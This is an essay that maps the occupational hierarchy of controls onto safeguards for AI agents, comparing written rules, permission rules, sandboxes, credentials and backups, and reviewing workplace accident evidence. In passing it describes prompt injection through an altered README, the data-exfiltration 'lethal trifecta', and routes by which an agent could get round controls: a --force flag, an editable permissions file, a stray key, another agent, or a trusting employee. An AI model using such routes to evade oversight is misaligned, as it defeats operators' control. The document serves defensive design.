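# Administrative and engineering controls as a way to think about safety rules for AI agents

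## The hierarchy of controls and how an AI agent works

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking of protective measures that safety professionals use to address workplace dangers. Removing the danger ranks first, physical barriers rank lower, and rules, training and warning signs rank lower still. The ranking was developed around machinery and chemicals, but it may also be useful for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. People who run agents often give them written instructions, such as "never delete production data". Such an instruction is much like a warning sign beside a machine, while taking away the agent's ability to delete the data is more like putting a guard over the blade. If the comparison holds, some of what safety engineers know about signs and guards should apply to agents.

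People who build and secure agents already make roughly this distinction in computer security terms. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, separates supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. UT Austin lecture slides describe an agent's boundary as "Enforced by the OS [operating system], not by good intentions". Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes this line from security guidance, "The model is never the control." These sources don't settle whether the workplace ranking fits agents, which depends on what the ranking contains and what each part of an agent does.

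### Hazard, exposure and control

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as the spinning blade of a table saw. Exposure is contact, or the chance of contact, between the hazard and someone it can hurt. A saw running in a locked, empty room is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. A control is any measure that makes harm from a hazard less likely or less severe. According to *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of the hierarchy of controls in healthcare, the first principle of most versions of the hierarchy is that safety incidents result from exposure to particular hazards.

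Writers on agents use the word "control" in much the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats risk as a product of a harm's likelihood and severity, and accordingly divides controls into prevention controls, which make failures rarer, and recovery controls, which limit the damage after a failure. For an agent, the hazard is a damaging action it can take, such as deleting a company's customer records. This would harm the company and its customers but not the agent, whereas a saw usually injures the person operating it.

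### The five levels, applied to a saw

The best-known version of the ranking comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of preference. A carpentry shop whose table saw has no blade guard can illustrate all five.

**Elimination** removes the hazard at its source. The shop could buy its timber already cut to size and sell the saw. This level comes first because it leaves no blade for anyone to touch. It also involves asking whether a task is necessary, which people tend not to do. *The Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health, describes a worker taking a sample and raises the question of whether anyone had considered if it was needed.

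**Substitution** replaces the hazard with a less dangerous one. The shop might do its lighter work on a scroll saw, which has a thin blade that moves up and down. A substitute can bring its own hazards, so CDC advises employers to compare its risks with those of the original.

**Engineering controls** keep the hazard from reaching the worker by changing the equipment or the workspace. Here that means fitting a guard, perhaps with a switch that cuts the motor when someone lifts it. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, counts machine safeguards among the changes that affect people's safety "without necessarily affecting their behavior". According to CDC, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from the user, resist tampering and do not make the work harder. A guard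 that slows every cut and comes off with a screwdriver fails the last two tests, and workers will probably leave it off much of the time.

**Administrative controls** change how people work to reduce how often, how long or how intensely they are exposed to a hazard. The shop could train its carpenters, rotate them between jobs, put up a sign about keeping hands clear, and allow only trained staff to use the saw. CDC also includes "limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery" at this level, which is slightly awkward because a notice and a lock on the saw room door both limit access, but only the notice depends on people obeying it. The same problem comes up with agents and passwords.

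**Personal protective equipment (PPE)** is gear that the exposed person wears. Safety glasses stop flying chips and earmuffs reduce the noise, but neither protects the carpenter's fingers.

The important division is between the third and fourth levels. According to CDC, the top three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and PPE require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. The lower levels are still useful when a higher one is chosen. A shop with a good machine guard still trains its staff and hands out safety glasses, and it has to rely on those measures while it waits for the guard to arrive.

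### Where the ranking came from

The modern list comes from longer, more physical ones. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, traces it to ten strategies that William Haddon published in 1973 and revised in 1980, and to twelve that W. G. Johnson published in 1975. Both men thought of an injury as a transfer of energy to a body that could not withstand it. Johnson's list starts with limiting the energy, then preventing or slowing its release, then placing barriers on the source, between the source and the person, and finally on the person. Haddon's list is similar but starts one step earlier, with preventing the creation of the hazard. Jensen considers this perhaps the most important difference between them, because Haddon's first step became the first level of nearly every later hierarchy.

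Unlike the modern pyramid, neither of these early lists includes rules, training or warnings as a strategy. Both end with what to do after harm has begun: contain it, then repair or rehabilitate whatever it damaged. The five NIOSH levels don't cover this stage, so neither a first-aid kit nor a backup of a deleted database has an obvious place in them.

The hierarchy later developed mostly through standards committees. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, reviewed the many competing lists in 2005 and argued the next year for a single list of six strategies ordered by effectiveness. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has built the same order into several voluntary standards. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, a 2022 article, traces the five-level version to what Manuele called the safety decision hierarchy. By 2008 Manuele could cite standards for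 packaging machinery, industrial robots and safety management systems that dealt with hazards at the design stage.

NIOSH promoted the same idea with Prevention through Design, an initiative launched in 2007. *Occupational safety and health, green chemistry, and sustainability* describes it as a seven-year national programme to design out hazards in everything from molecules to buildings. Starting early has a practical benefit because, as CDC points out, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process but the simplest and cheapest when the process is still being designed.

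No single version of the hierarchy is official for everyone. NIOSH's *Engineering Controls*, a page archived in 2012, presents the five levels as "one representation of this hierarchy". Nancy Johnson's *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (2024), written for the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, likewise calls the pyramid just one version of a flexible concept. The University of Washington's *Hazard Prevention and Control*, a course text, merges elimination and substitution into one level. Healthcare researchers often use three tiers, which *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* lists as elimination or substitution, then design controls, then administrative controls, with PPE left out.

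Warnings are classified less consistently than any other control. ANSI gives them a separate level, below engineering controls and above administrative ones. In five-level versions of the hierarchy, a sign normally counts as administrative, although some systems have treated warnings as engineering controls. This matters for the comparison with agents because a written instruction is supposed to resemble a warning.

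Jensen doubts that such a fine ranking makes sense. His scheme has only three priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and sorts nine strategies under them without ranking the strategies within a priority. Warnings, training and procedures share a level with PPE and with recovery after an incident. His example is a noisy room. A sign on the door telling people to wear hearing protection is worth having, but it protects nobody on its own. People also need earmuffs, a convenient place to find them, training in how to wear them and a rule that someone enforces. Each measure may help a little alone, but they help much more together. This is a fair argument against strictly ranking the lower levels, but Jensen still puts every administrative method below every engineering one, so signs remain below guards.

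### The loop inside an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. What makes it an agent is an ordinary program wrapped around it, which engineers often call a harness. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, the coding agent that he helps to build at OpenAI. Stripped of detail, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program assembles a prompt, which is a body of text containing the user's request, any standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
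2. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program carries out the request.
4. The program adds the result to the prompt as text and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool request in it. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first produces a command to display the file, and the program runs it and includes the file's contents in the next prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

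An AI model cannot open or change a file directly. It writes a command, which a separate program may or may not run. Developers can make an agent safer by training the model. They can also leave the model unchanged and add written rules to its input, or use a sandbox or a restricted credential to limit the effects of its output.

**Written rules** are added at step 1. A written rule is a natural-language instruction about what the agent must or must not do, wherever it is stored. Codex gathers the user's standing instructions from several places and inserts them before the request. Each item in the prompt has a role, such as developer or user, that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads such instructions from files called CLAUDE.md and passes them to the model as a message. Anthropic's documentation describes these files as "context,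 not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. A rule against deleting production data can make the model less likely to write a deletion command at step 2, but it has no further effect if the model writes one anyway.

The program can still check the command before running it, between steps 2 and 3. Claude Code does this with what Anthropic calls permission rules. A permission rule is a pattern that matches certain commands, such as those beginning with "git push", the usual command for sending code to a shared repository. The program compares the model's request with the pattern and refuses any match. An organisation could write "never push directly to main" (main being the shared copy of the code) in a CLAUDE.md file, or it could block the push command with a permission rule. Both can be called rules, and their wording may be nearly identical, but the program enforces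 only the second. Even so, the pattern can miss a push phrased in an unusual way. Before running a command, the program can also show an approval prompt and wait for a person to allow or refuse the action.

**The sandbox** works at step 3. It is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) enforces the limits. By default, OpenAI's Codex runs without network access, and on a user's own machine the sandbox typically confines it to the current project folder. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a script cannot get around them by launching a second script. If a command tries to delete a file outside that folder, the operating system blocks it and the model receives an error message at step 4.

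Codex also describes the sandbox to the model in the opening prompt, but the operating system enforces it and would refuse the same commands if the description were deleted. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from other sources run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

**Credentials** also matter at step 3, whenever a tool contacts another system. A credential is a password, key or token that the other system checks before letting the agent act there. Once a remote database receives a valid key, the key's permissions, not the sandbox on the laptop, determine what the agent can do there. A read-only key, for example, lets the agent look up customer records but not delete them. Where the key is stored matters too, because if the agent can open the file that contains it, one command is enough to copy the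 key into the prompt. NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets without sharing them with the agent, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps credentials outside the virtual machine where commands run.

**Prompt injection** is text that an agent reads while working and that steers it against the wishes of the person it works for. It usually enters at step 4. In Anthropic's example, an attacker has altered a README, which the agent loads over a legitimate connection to the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker's instructions arrive in the same prompt as the user's and compete with the written rules, because both act only on what the model writes next. The sandbox acts after the model has written it, so its restrictions still apply when an injection has got past the model's judgement, as Anthropic's documentation points out.

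## Why workplace safety ranks rules below physical safeguards

The argument for preferring guards to warning signs in the workplace depends on several claims about how people behave around hazards. Accident studies support some of these claims better than others, and safety researchers have raised serious objections to the whole ranking.

### The reasons for the ranking

CDC's phrase for the advantage of the higher levels, "without significant human interaction", covers several separate claims.

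The most basic reason for ranking rules lower is that a worker has to remember a rule every time it applies. If a carpenter makes 200 cuts a day and forgets to keep his hands clear only once in 10,000 cuts, he still has a lapse about every 50 working days. Most of these lapses won't injure him, but a guard would cover the blade during all of them. Scharf, Vaught and colleagues (2001) point out in *Toward a Typology of Dynamic and Hazardous Work Environments* that workers usually face hazards while busy with a job, so they have to split their attention. Few people can stay vigilant hour after hour, which is a particular problem in jobs such as truck driving.

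Following a safety rule also often takes time, and supervisors notice lost time more readily than an avoided risk. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a 2024 report from Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that when safety conflicts with a production target, managers often put productivity first. A fixed guard gives the same protection on a busy day as on a quiet one, provided nobody removes it.

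Another claim is that rules become less effective without supervision. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review by Johnny Dyreborg and ten colleagues, describes administrative controls as dependent on monitoring. It also notes that programmes that reward safe behaviour seem to lose their effect when the rewards stop. A physical guard needs maintenance too, but much less of it. CDC says that engineering controls can cost more at first than rules or protective equipment but tend to be cheaper to run, especially when they protect many workers.

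Finally, breaking a rule often goes unnoticed. A carpenter who reaches past a moving blade and isn't hurt leaves no evidence that he broke the rule, and he may conclude that the rule was unnecessary. DGUV makes a similar point about near accidents, which usually have no consequences and so attract little attention. By contrast, an inspector can see that a guard is missing. This is probably the weakest reason, because physical safeguards can also fail unnoticed. If someone permanently disables a safety switch, the next person to use the machine may not know.

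If these claims are right, measures that need no cooperation from workers should prevent more injuries than training does. Engineering controls should also lose some of their advantage when workers can choose whether to use them.

### What the accident studies found

Dyreborg and colleagues tested the first prediction across many kinds of work. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100 evaluations of 120 safety interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces with and without the intervention, before and after the change, and 54 tracked injuries or similar outcomes over time. The review covers almost 32 million participants, but two national prevention measures account for 31.7 million of them. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low.

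They reported most results as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of injury with and without an intervention, so 0.5 means that the intervention halved the odds and 1 means that it made no difference. The 95% interval shows the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the study can't rule out that the intervention did nothing. The main pooled results for injuries were as follows:

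| Type of intervention | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Passive engineering controls, which work without a decision to use them | Not separated | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) |
| Combined measures aimed at both individuals and organisations | Up to 12 months | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Counselling and group discussion | Up to 12 months | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
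| Teaching and education | Up to 12 months | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Enforcement of safety law | 12–36 months | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Physical training | Up to 12 months | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that these results agree with the hierarchy of controls. Engineering controls worked best, while teaching on its own had no clear effect. They add that training still matters but doesn't work without other efforts.

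The gap in the table probably overstates the difference. The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls comes from only two studies, one of a safer case cutter (a knife for opening boxes) and one of a safer hospital container for used needles and blades. The container's odds ratio was 0.18 for container-related injuries, the kind of result that went into the pooled figure, but 0.85 for all injuries from sharp instruments, a much smaller reduction. Engineering controls usually target one hazard, and researchers often judge them on that hazard alone. Training programmes often try to reduce every kind of injury at once, which is a much harder test.

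The comparison between engineering and education is also indirect. Most of the controlled studies compared an intervention with the workplace's existing practice, and only five compared one intervention with another. The results for the two approaches therefore come from different workers facing different hazards.

The review found only two interventions that it could classify as administrative controls, and it judged the evidence "insufficient". One was a crime prevention programme for liquor stores that involved cash handling, lighting and signs, so it wasn't purely a set of rules. The other was a set of precautions for nurses handling blood and body fluids, which seems to have had little effect on their main source of exposure. The results on teaching cover one part of the administrative level, but they don't show how well a written rule works, with or without enforcement.

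The review's engineering category is also broader than NIOSH's. It includes elimination and substitution, as well as a trial of double gloves for surgeons and a study of a new protective uniform for New York firefighters. NIOSH would class the gloves and the uniform as PPE. The review therefore supports a rough division between changing physical conditions and changing behaviour, but it can't confirm the order of all five levels.

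The review has other limits. The reviewers couldn't assess publication bias, the tendency for successful interventions to be published more often than failures. They also found no studies of engineering controls in construction, one of the industries where safety matters most. Their search is now more than a decade old.

### Safer devices compared with training

Needlestick injuries give a clearer test because they are a specific hazard that hospitals often record. A healthcare worker who is accidentally jabbed by a needle can catch an infection from a patient's blood. Hospitals can replace ordinary needles with devices that cover the point or work without a needle, or they can teach staff to handle ordinary needles more carefully.

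Dyreborg and colleagues describe two studies in which hospitals trained staff to use safer devices and then removed the old ones. In one, the injury rate fell by 80% after the hospital introduced a safer butterfly needle (a small needle with plastic wings). In the other, replacing conventional needles cut the rate by 51%. A Texas hospital introduced safety syringes and needleless drip systems but left the older devices available, and its rate fell by only 22%. This fits the prediction that an engineering control works less well when people can choose not to use it, although differences between the hospitals could also explain some of the gap.

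The individual hospital studies are better evidence for this claim than the review's pooled figures. Among studies that tracked injuries over time, the pooled odds ratio was 0.58 for passive engineering controls and 0.55 for active ones, which require the worker to do something. The two estimates are almost identical, and the main difference is that the passive one is more precise, though the reviewers took the results as a sign that passive controls work better.

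Teaching alone has a poorer record of preventing needle injuries. A study of student nurses in China tested a one-hour lecture and a 20-minute video. Injuries fell, but the result was uncertain and 22 of the 56 students dropped out. In Iran, nurses reported slightly more injuries after a teaching programme, perhaps because it encouraged them to report injuries.

However, one randomised trial that tested both approaches in hospital wards doesn't support the ranking. The odds of injury were 28% lower with safety needles and 55% lower with a one-hour interactive session on preventing injuries. Neither result was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for the odds ratios were wide (0.29 to 1.83 for the needles, 0.15 to 1.31 for the session), so either measure could have been the better one. The trial was too imprecise to count against the ranking, but its result is relevant wherever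 needlestick injuries are cited as proof of it.

Studies of other tools mostly favour safer equipment over training. Young, inexperienced workers who received a safer case cutter had about half the odds of injury of those with the traditional one. A 15-minute training session reduced the odds by only 9%, and neither result was statistically significant. Among residential builders who used pneumatic nail guns, injuries per hour of use fell by 43% over four years as safer triggers and training both became more common. The safer trigger had the larger effect across the workforce in every year.

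Logging in West Virginia provides the starkest contrast. Companies that began cutting trees with feller-bunchers, machines that take over some of the most dangerous chainsaw work, had an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14–0.52) compared with the rest of the industry. A separate safety initiative in the state gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives, and had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44–2.27). Companies were not randomly assigned to these programmes, and those that could afford the machines may have been safer for other reasons. Even so, the difference is large, and both studies cover the same work in the same place.

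Laws show a similar pattern. After the United States required hospitals to use safer needles, needlestick injuries fell, with an odds ratio of 0.68. A federal rule requiring training for surface miners produced no consistent reduction in injuries. Both laws were rules, but the needle law required employers to change their equipment.

### Whether the levels have a fixed order

Jensen, whose three-priority scheme puts warnings and protective equipment on the same level, objects to how people built the longer lists. He says they sorted the strategies into categories and then assumed that the categories ran from most to least effective. But a strategy's effect depends on how people apply it. Substitution, for example, can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much safer the replacement is. Replacing a strong solvent with a slightly weaker one would count as substitution, yet good ventilation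 would probably protect workers better.

Results from the lower levels support him. A Norwegian metalworking firm made eye protection compulsory and, after two warnings, fired workers who still refused to wear it. According to Dyreborg and colleagues, eye injuries fell by about 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. The firm had combined protective equipment with an enforced rule, which are the bottom two levels of the hierarchy. The study covered one workplace and had no comparison group, so the true effect may be smaller, but few engineering controls in the review did as well.

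Even so, Jensen ranks administrative methods below engineering ones because they "ultimately depend on performance by humans", whom safety professionals normally consider less reliable than equipment. The Norwegian firm doesn't really contradict this, because its rule worked through continued enforcement by managers, with supervision and dismissals that a machine guard wouldn't require.

### Guards also depend on people

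Scharf and colleagues, six of whom worked at NIOSH, raise the more basic objection that every level of the hierarchy needs active participation from workers unless the hazard is completely gone. Workers have to operate and maintain engineering controls, notice when they break down, and sometimes go behind the barrier, so training is part of almost every control. They suggest that in practice the levels work "more like a simultaneity than a strict hierarchy".

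In mining, farming, construction and transport, hazards keep changing and employers often can't isolate them. In longwall mining, a method of cutting coal along a wide face, the pressure of the unsupported roof helps to break up the coal. The work depends on this hazard, so miners have to manage it rather than remove it. Controls can also interfere with each other. When mines introduced remotely operated machines, operators were less likely to be trapped by a falling roof but more likely to be struck by the equipment. The hierarchy of controls doesn't deal well with such interactions because it ranks controls for one hazard at a time.

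This is right, but controls differ in how much participation they need. Someone might need to inspect a guard once a week, whereas a worker has to follow a rule at every cut. The paper's discussion of tractors shows why this matters. Once a tractor tips too far, it usually finishes overturning in less than two seconds, which leaves the driver almost no time to apply training. A rollbar still protects the driver at that point. It works properly only if the driver has fastened the seatbelt, but that takes one action at the start of the journey.

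Workers often disable guards on purpose, which is a harder problem for the ranking. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a study of German metalworking companies in which occupational safety experts returned 940 questionnaires. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently tampered with 14% of protective devices and temporarily tampered with another 23%. These figures are estimates rather than counts, but they are far too high for a few reckless employees to explain.

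The researchers also examined 202 actual cases. Tampering was common when workers were setting up a machine or looking for a fault, often because the guard stopped them from seeing what the machine was doing. Some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard. Workers saved time, rarely faced consequences and underestimated the added danger. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) notes that the problem is also widespread on newer machines.

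People seem to have continued defeating safeguards. Between 2020 and 2022, DGUV surveyed 839 people for its more recent study, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where this was permanent. This doesn't show a fall from the earlier study's 37%, which was a share of protective devices rather than machines. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

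In the survey, about 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. Respondents also estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% where they didn't. The accident rate was about twice as high in the companies where managers tolerated it (36.8% against 17.9%).

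So a guard that workers can remove depends partly on an administrative control, the rule against removing it. This weakens the claim that barriers keep working once installed. KANBrief still proposes a mostly engineering remedy, in which designers give machines safe ways to carry out setup and repairs so that workers have less reason to defeat the guard. Many of the guards in these surveys evidently failed CDC's tests that a guard should resist tampering and not make the work harder.

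### The dispute in healthcare

Hospitals have widely adopted the hierarchy, but some researchers doubt that it suits hospitals. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Elisa Liberati and two colleagues classified 42 controls that clinical teams planned at four NHS hospitals. The teams wanted to get better at treating sepsis, preventing blood clots and using medicines safely. Thirty-five of the controls were administrative and six were engineering controls. Only one, replacing several types of pump with a standard model, counted as substitution.

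Liberati and colleagues think the ranking itself may be at fault, although another explanation is that hospitals are bad at designing strong controls. Part of their reason is that the ranking's labels hide large differences. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and there is no reason to expect the same results from both. A Swedish study, included in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, tested several ways of changing drivers' behaviour at one telephone company. Practical driving lessons cut the odds of an accident by 40% over the medium term and group discussions cut them by 47%, while a campaign of films and pamphlets was followed by a possible increase.

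Liberati and colleagues also argue that a control has to fit its hazard. If nurses make mistakes because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment. A control also needs support from managers and influential clinicians, and its place in the hierarchy doesn't show whether it has that support. They would prefer an unranked list of strategies from which hospitals could choose according to the setting.

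The point about fit seems correct, and a defender of the hierarchy can accept it, since a guard on the wrong machine protects nobody, however high guards rank. But the study classified the teams' plans without measuring whether they worked, so it can't show that the 35 administrative controls were effective. Some of the labels were also debatable. A trolley that kept sepsis equipment within easy reach counted as administrative, although it changed the physical surroundings. The two researchers who sorted the controls initially disagreed on about one in seven.

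The NHS has kept the hierarchy despite the criticism. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national course in England that encouraged patient safety specialists to use the hierarchy when judging how effective a safety measure might be. The NHS put the course out to tender in 2023, and more than 650 people joined.

### A default order for choosing controls

The ranking is most useful as an order in which to look for controls. People who have just found a hazard often turn to training and procedures, as the hospital teams did. Starting at the top makes them ask, before they write another rule, whether they can remove or block the hazard. The evidence on needles and logging suggests that asking this is worth the effort, especially if they can also take away the dangerous alternative.

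CDC claims only that the order reflects "general effectiveness", so there can be exceptions. An employer could reasonably prefer a strictly enforced eyewear rule to a guard that workers remove whenever the machine jams. Employers often don't have to choose a single control. For cases where a redesign would take too long, Johnson describes combining several controls until the remaining risk is acceptable.

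## Sorting an agent's safeguards into the five levels

Applying the ranking to an agent means deciding which level each safeguard belongs to. A safeguard's name doesn't reliably show its level, since a line in a CLAUDE.md file and an enforced permission setting can both be called rules.

### A two-question test

The hardest line to draw is between engineering and administrative controls. Two questions usually settle it:

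1. The barrier question: if the model chose the forbidden action, would something outside the model stand in the way?
2. The judgement question: does that thing work without anyone's judgement at that moment?

A written rule fails the barrier question because it cannot stop a model that has already chosen to delete the records, so it is an administrative control. A sandbox is an engineering control. It passes both questions because the operating system blocks the command whether or not anyone is watching.

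Some safeguards pass only the barrier question. An approval prompt holds an action until a person has judged it, and a filter model holds it until the filter has. Either can stop a deletion, but only if the person or model judges it correctly, so these safeguards fall somewhere between administrative and engineering controls.

CDC prefers the higher levels because they need little human interaction. The test adapts this reasoning to agents by adding that a good control shouldn't rely on the model's own choices either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, similarly separates deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network limits, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag likely attacks. It also describes limits outside the agent's reasoning as valuable when an attacker can't override them by manipulating what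 the agent reads.

The UT Austin slides also use two questions, but different ones: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" These separate boundaries from approvals, which helps someone configuring permissions. The questions don't cover written rules, which are neither boundaries nor approvals.

Whether a safeguard passes the barrier question can depend on small details of its setup. In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, Wayne applies the five levels to ordinary software work. At one of his jobs, it was safest to release new versions outside busy hours, so the team made the release script check the time and give an error if anyone ran it then. Wayne counts this as turning an administrative control into an engineering one. He adds in a footnote that the script had a "--force" option, which presumably skipped the check. If an agent running the script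 could use "--force" itself, the check would prevent accidental releases during busy hours but not deliberate ones. The check would then fail the barrier question, as would a permission setting in a file that the agent can edit.

Wayne also describes a long discussion about confirmation boxes that make the user type a database's name before deleting it. He thinks one could reasonably call such a box either an engineering or an administrative control. For an agent, the classification depends on who types the name. If the agent can type it, nothing outside the model prevents the deletion, but if a person has to, the box is an approval prompt.

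### A clear case for each level

Suppose that a company wants an agent to answer questions about its customers, and the hazard is that the agent might delete their records.

| Level | Clear case for an agent | What happens if the model tries to delete the records |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Not giving the agent the task, or not giving it a database tool | It has no means of doing so |
| Substitution | Giving it a copy of the database, or fake data | It deletes the copy or the fake data |
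| Engineering controls | A sandbox, network limits or a narrow credential, such as a read-only key | The operating system, network or database refuses |
| Administrative controls | Written rules for the agent, and procedures for the staff who run it | The deletion goes through |
| PPE (nearest match) | Backups and undo | The deletion goes through, and staff restore the records |

The table assumes that each safeguard is the only one in place and that the company has set it up properly. It also leaves out how often the model would attempt the action the safeguard is there to prevent. A written rule is meant to reduce those attempts and may make them much rarer.

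**Elimination and engineering** controls can come from the same settings file. If a Claude Code user denies a whole tool by name, the program removes it from the model's context, so the model never sees it. This comes close to elimination. A narrower rule, such as one against commands beginning with "rm" (the usual command for deleting files), is an engineering control. According to Anthropic's documentation, it leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls.

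Removing a tool eliminates the hazard only if no other tool can do the same damage. The University of Vermont makes this point in its guidance on Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the separate tool that reads files. An organisation that wants to keep the agent away from a file therefore has to consider both routes.

Elimination can also mean breaking up a dangerous combination of abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An email agent with all three can read an attacker's message, collect private emails and send them out. Some people propose that no agent should have all three at once. An agent that can't communicate externally may still read the attacker's instructions, but it can't send the emails out. Removing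 an ability makes the agent less useful, which is also the usual drawback of elimination in a workplace.

**Substitution** replaces what the agent could damage with something that matters less. Wayne's example is a server that can access only a read replica, a copy of the live database that accepts no changes. Deletion commands would do nothing, and even destroying the copy wouldn't lose the data. His rule of thumb, which he calls imperfect, is that engineering controls can fail but substitutions can't. Someone could set a permission wrongly and leave the live database open to deletion, but an agent connected only to the copy can't reach the original.

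The best substitute depends on the hazard. A copy of the customer database protects the original from deletion but doesn't prevent leaks, because it contains the same names and addresses. Fake data helps with both. Anthropic suggests using fake data to try out remote tools from outside its reviewed directory, since such a tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

**Engineering controls** for agents can be built into their tools as well as the operating system. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends this for agents that operate laboratory instruments, advising developers, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries." For example, a tool should reject commands to an instrument that is already busy and prevent a mistaken call from damaging equipment.

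**Administrative controls** for agents are rules either for the model, such as a line in a CLAUDE.md file, or for staff, such as a policy that nobody runs the agent on the live database without a colleague present. Lukas Schwab, in a blog post on the hierarchy of controls, puts anything that software engineers must read, learn in training or enforce in code review at this level. The same reasoning applies to anything a model must read and follow. When a developer wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook (a check that runs before the tool does) instead of a written instruction.

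### Backups as the nearest match to PPE

Of the five levels, PPE fits agents worst. A respirator protects the person exposed to the hazard, but an agent's mistakes usually put data at risk. Backups protect that data, so they are the closest match, though a loose one.

Wayne leaves backups out of the hierarchy because he takes it to be about preventing injuries, not recovering from them. Safety glasses protect the eye when a chip flies, while a backup helps only after the damage is done. Wayne knows the value of recovery from his time as a junior developer, when he ran a command on the live system instead of his own machine and had to learn how to restore the live database. Jensen's three-priority scheme would include backups, since it puts recovery on the same level as PPE.

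Wayne looked for other kinds of PPE in software without much success. A red background in the window connected to the live system might count, because it helps the person at the keyboard. Every example he found of equipment "worn" by the system itself was arguably an engineering control. He points out that PPE is a separate object between a person and a hazard, but anything between a person and software is also software.

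The level that undo belongs to depends on how it works. Some databases never erase anything and record each deletion as a new entry, which a later entry can reverse. Wayne treats such a database as a substitution because it makes deleting a record less dangerous. A nightly backup leaves the deletion just as dangerous but lets staff repair most of the damage.

PPE comes last in the workplace partly because it works only when people use it correctly and consistently. Backups can run automatically every night, so their main weakness is instead that they don't cover every kind of harm. Restoring a database brings back deleted records, but it can't retrieve records that an agent has sent to a stranger. Backups also need protection, because an agent that can delete both the database and its backups could leave nothing to restore. A company might keep the backups in an account that the agent has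 no credential for, which is an engineering control protecting the PPE.

### Where a revoked credential belongs

Withdrawing an agent's credential is one of the most useful things a company can do, but it is hard to assign to one of the five levels. Suppose the agent has a key that can delete customer records, and the company revokes it. The database now rejects the key, so the agent can no longer delete the records. The company has therefore eliminated the hazard for that agent.

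The company's records can still be deleted, though. A senior engineer or a nightly clean-up script may have a key that allows it. The database's check on keys prevents the agent from deleting them, so for the organisation the revocation is an engineering control.

If a shop takes away one carpenter's key to the saw room, nobody would say it has eliminated the table saw, because the blade is still there. With agents, it is easy to mistake removing access for eliminating the hazard, so it helps to say for whom the hazard has gone. Schwab's example of eliminating a hazard for everyone is deleting a table of sensitive data that nobody has used for a long time, since no agent, employee or attacker can leak data the company no longer holds.

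If the company classifies the hazard as eliminated, it may stop looking for other ways the agent could reach the same records. The agent might find another key in a file it can open, ask a second agent whose key still works, or suggest a command that a trusting employee then runs. Someone could also issue the agent a new key in a minute or two, much as a worker can unbolt a guard. If the company classifies the safeguard as an engineering control instead, it has a reason to check now and then that the control is still in place.

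It also matters whose credential the agent was using. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine gets its own token for each session, with reduced permissions. Anthropic notes that this token can be revoked independently of the user's, so the company can cut off the agent while the employee keeps working. If the agent had been using the employee's credential, revoking it would have locked out the employee too, so people would probably hesitate to do it.

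CDC lists limited access among administrative controls, but under the two-question test it can also be an engineering control. It is administrative if a notice tells the agent not to use its key, and an engineering control if the database rejects the key.

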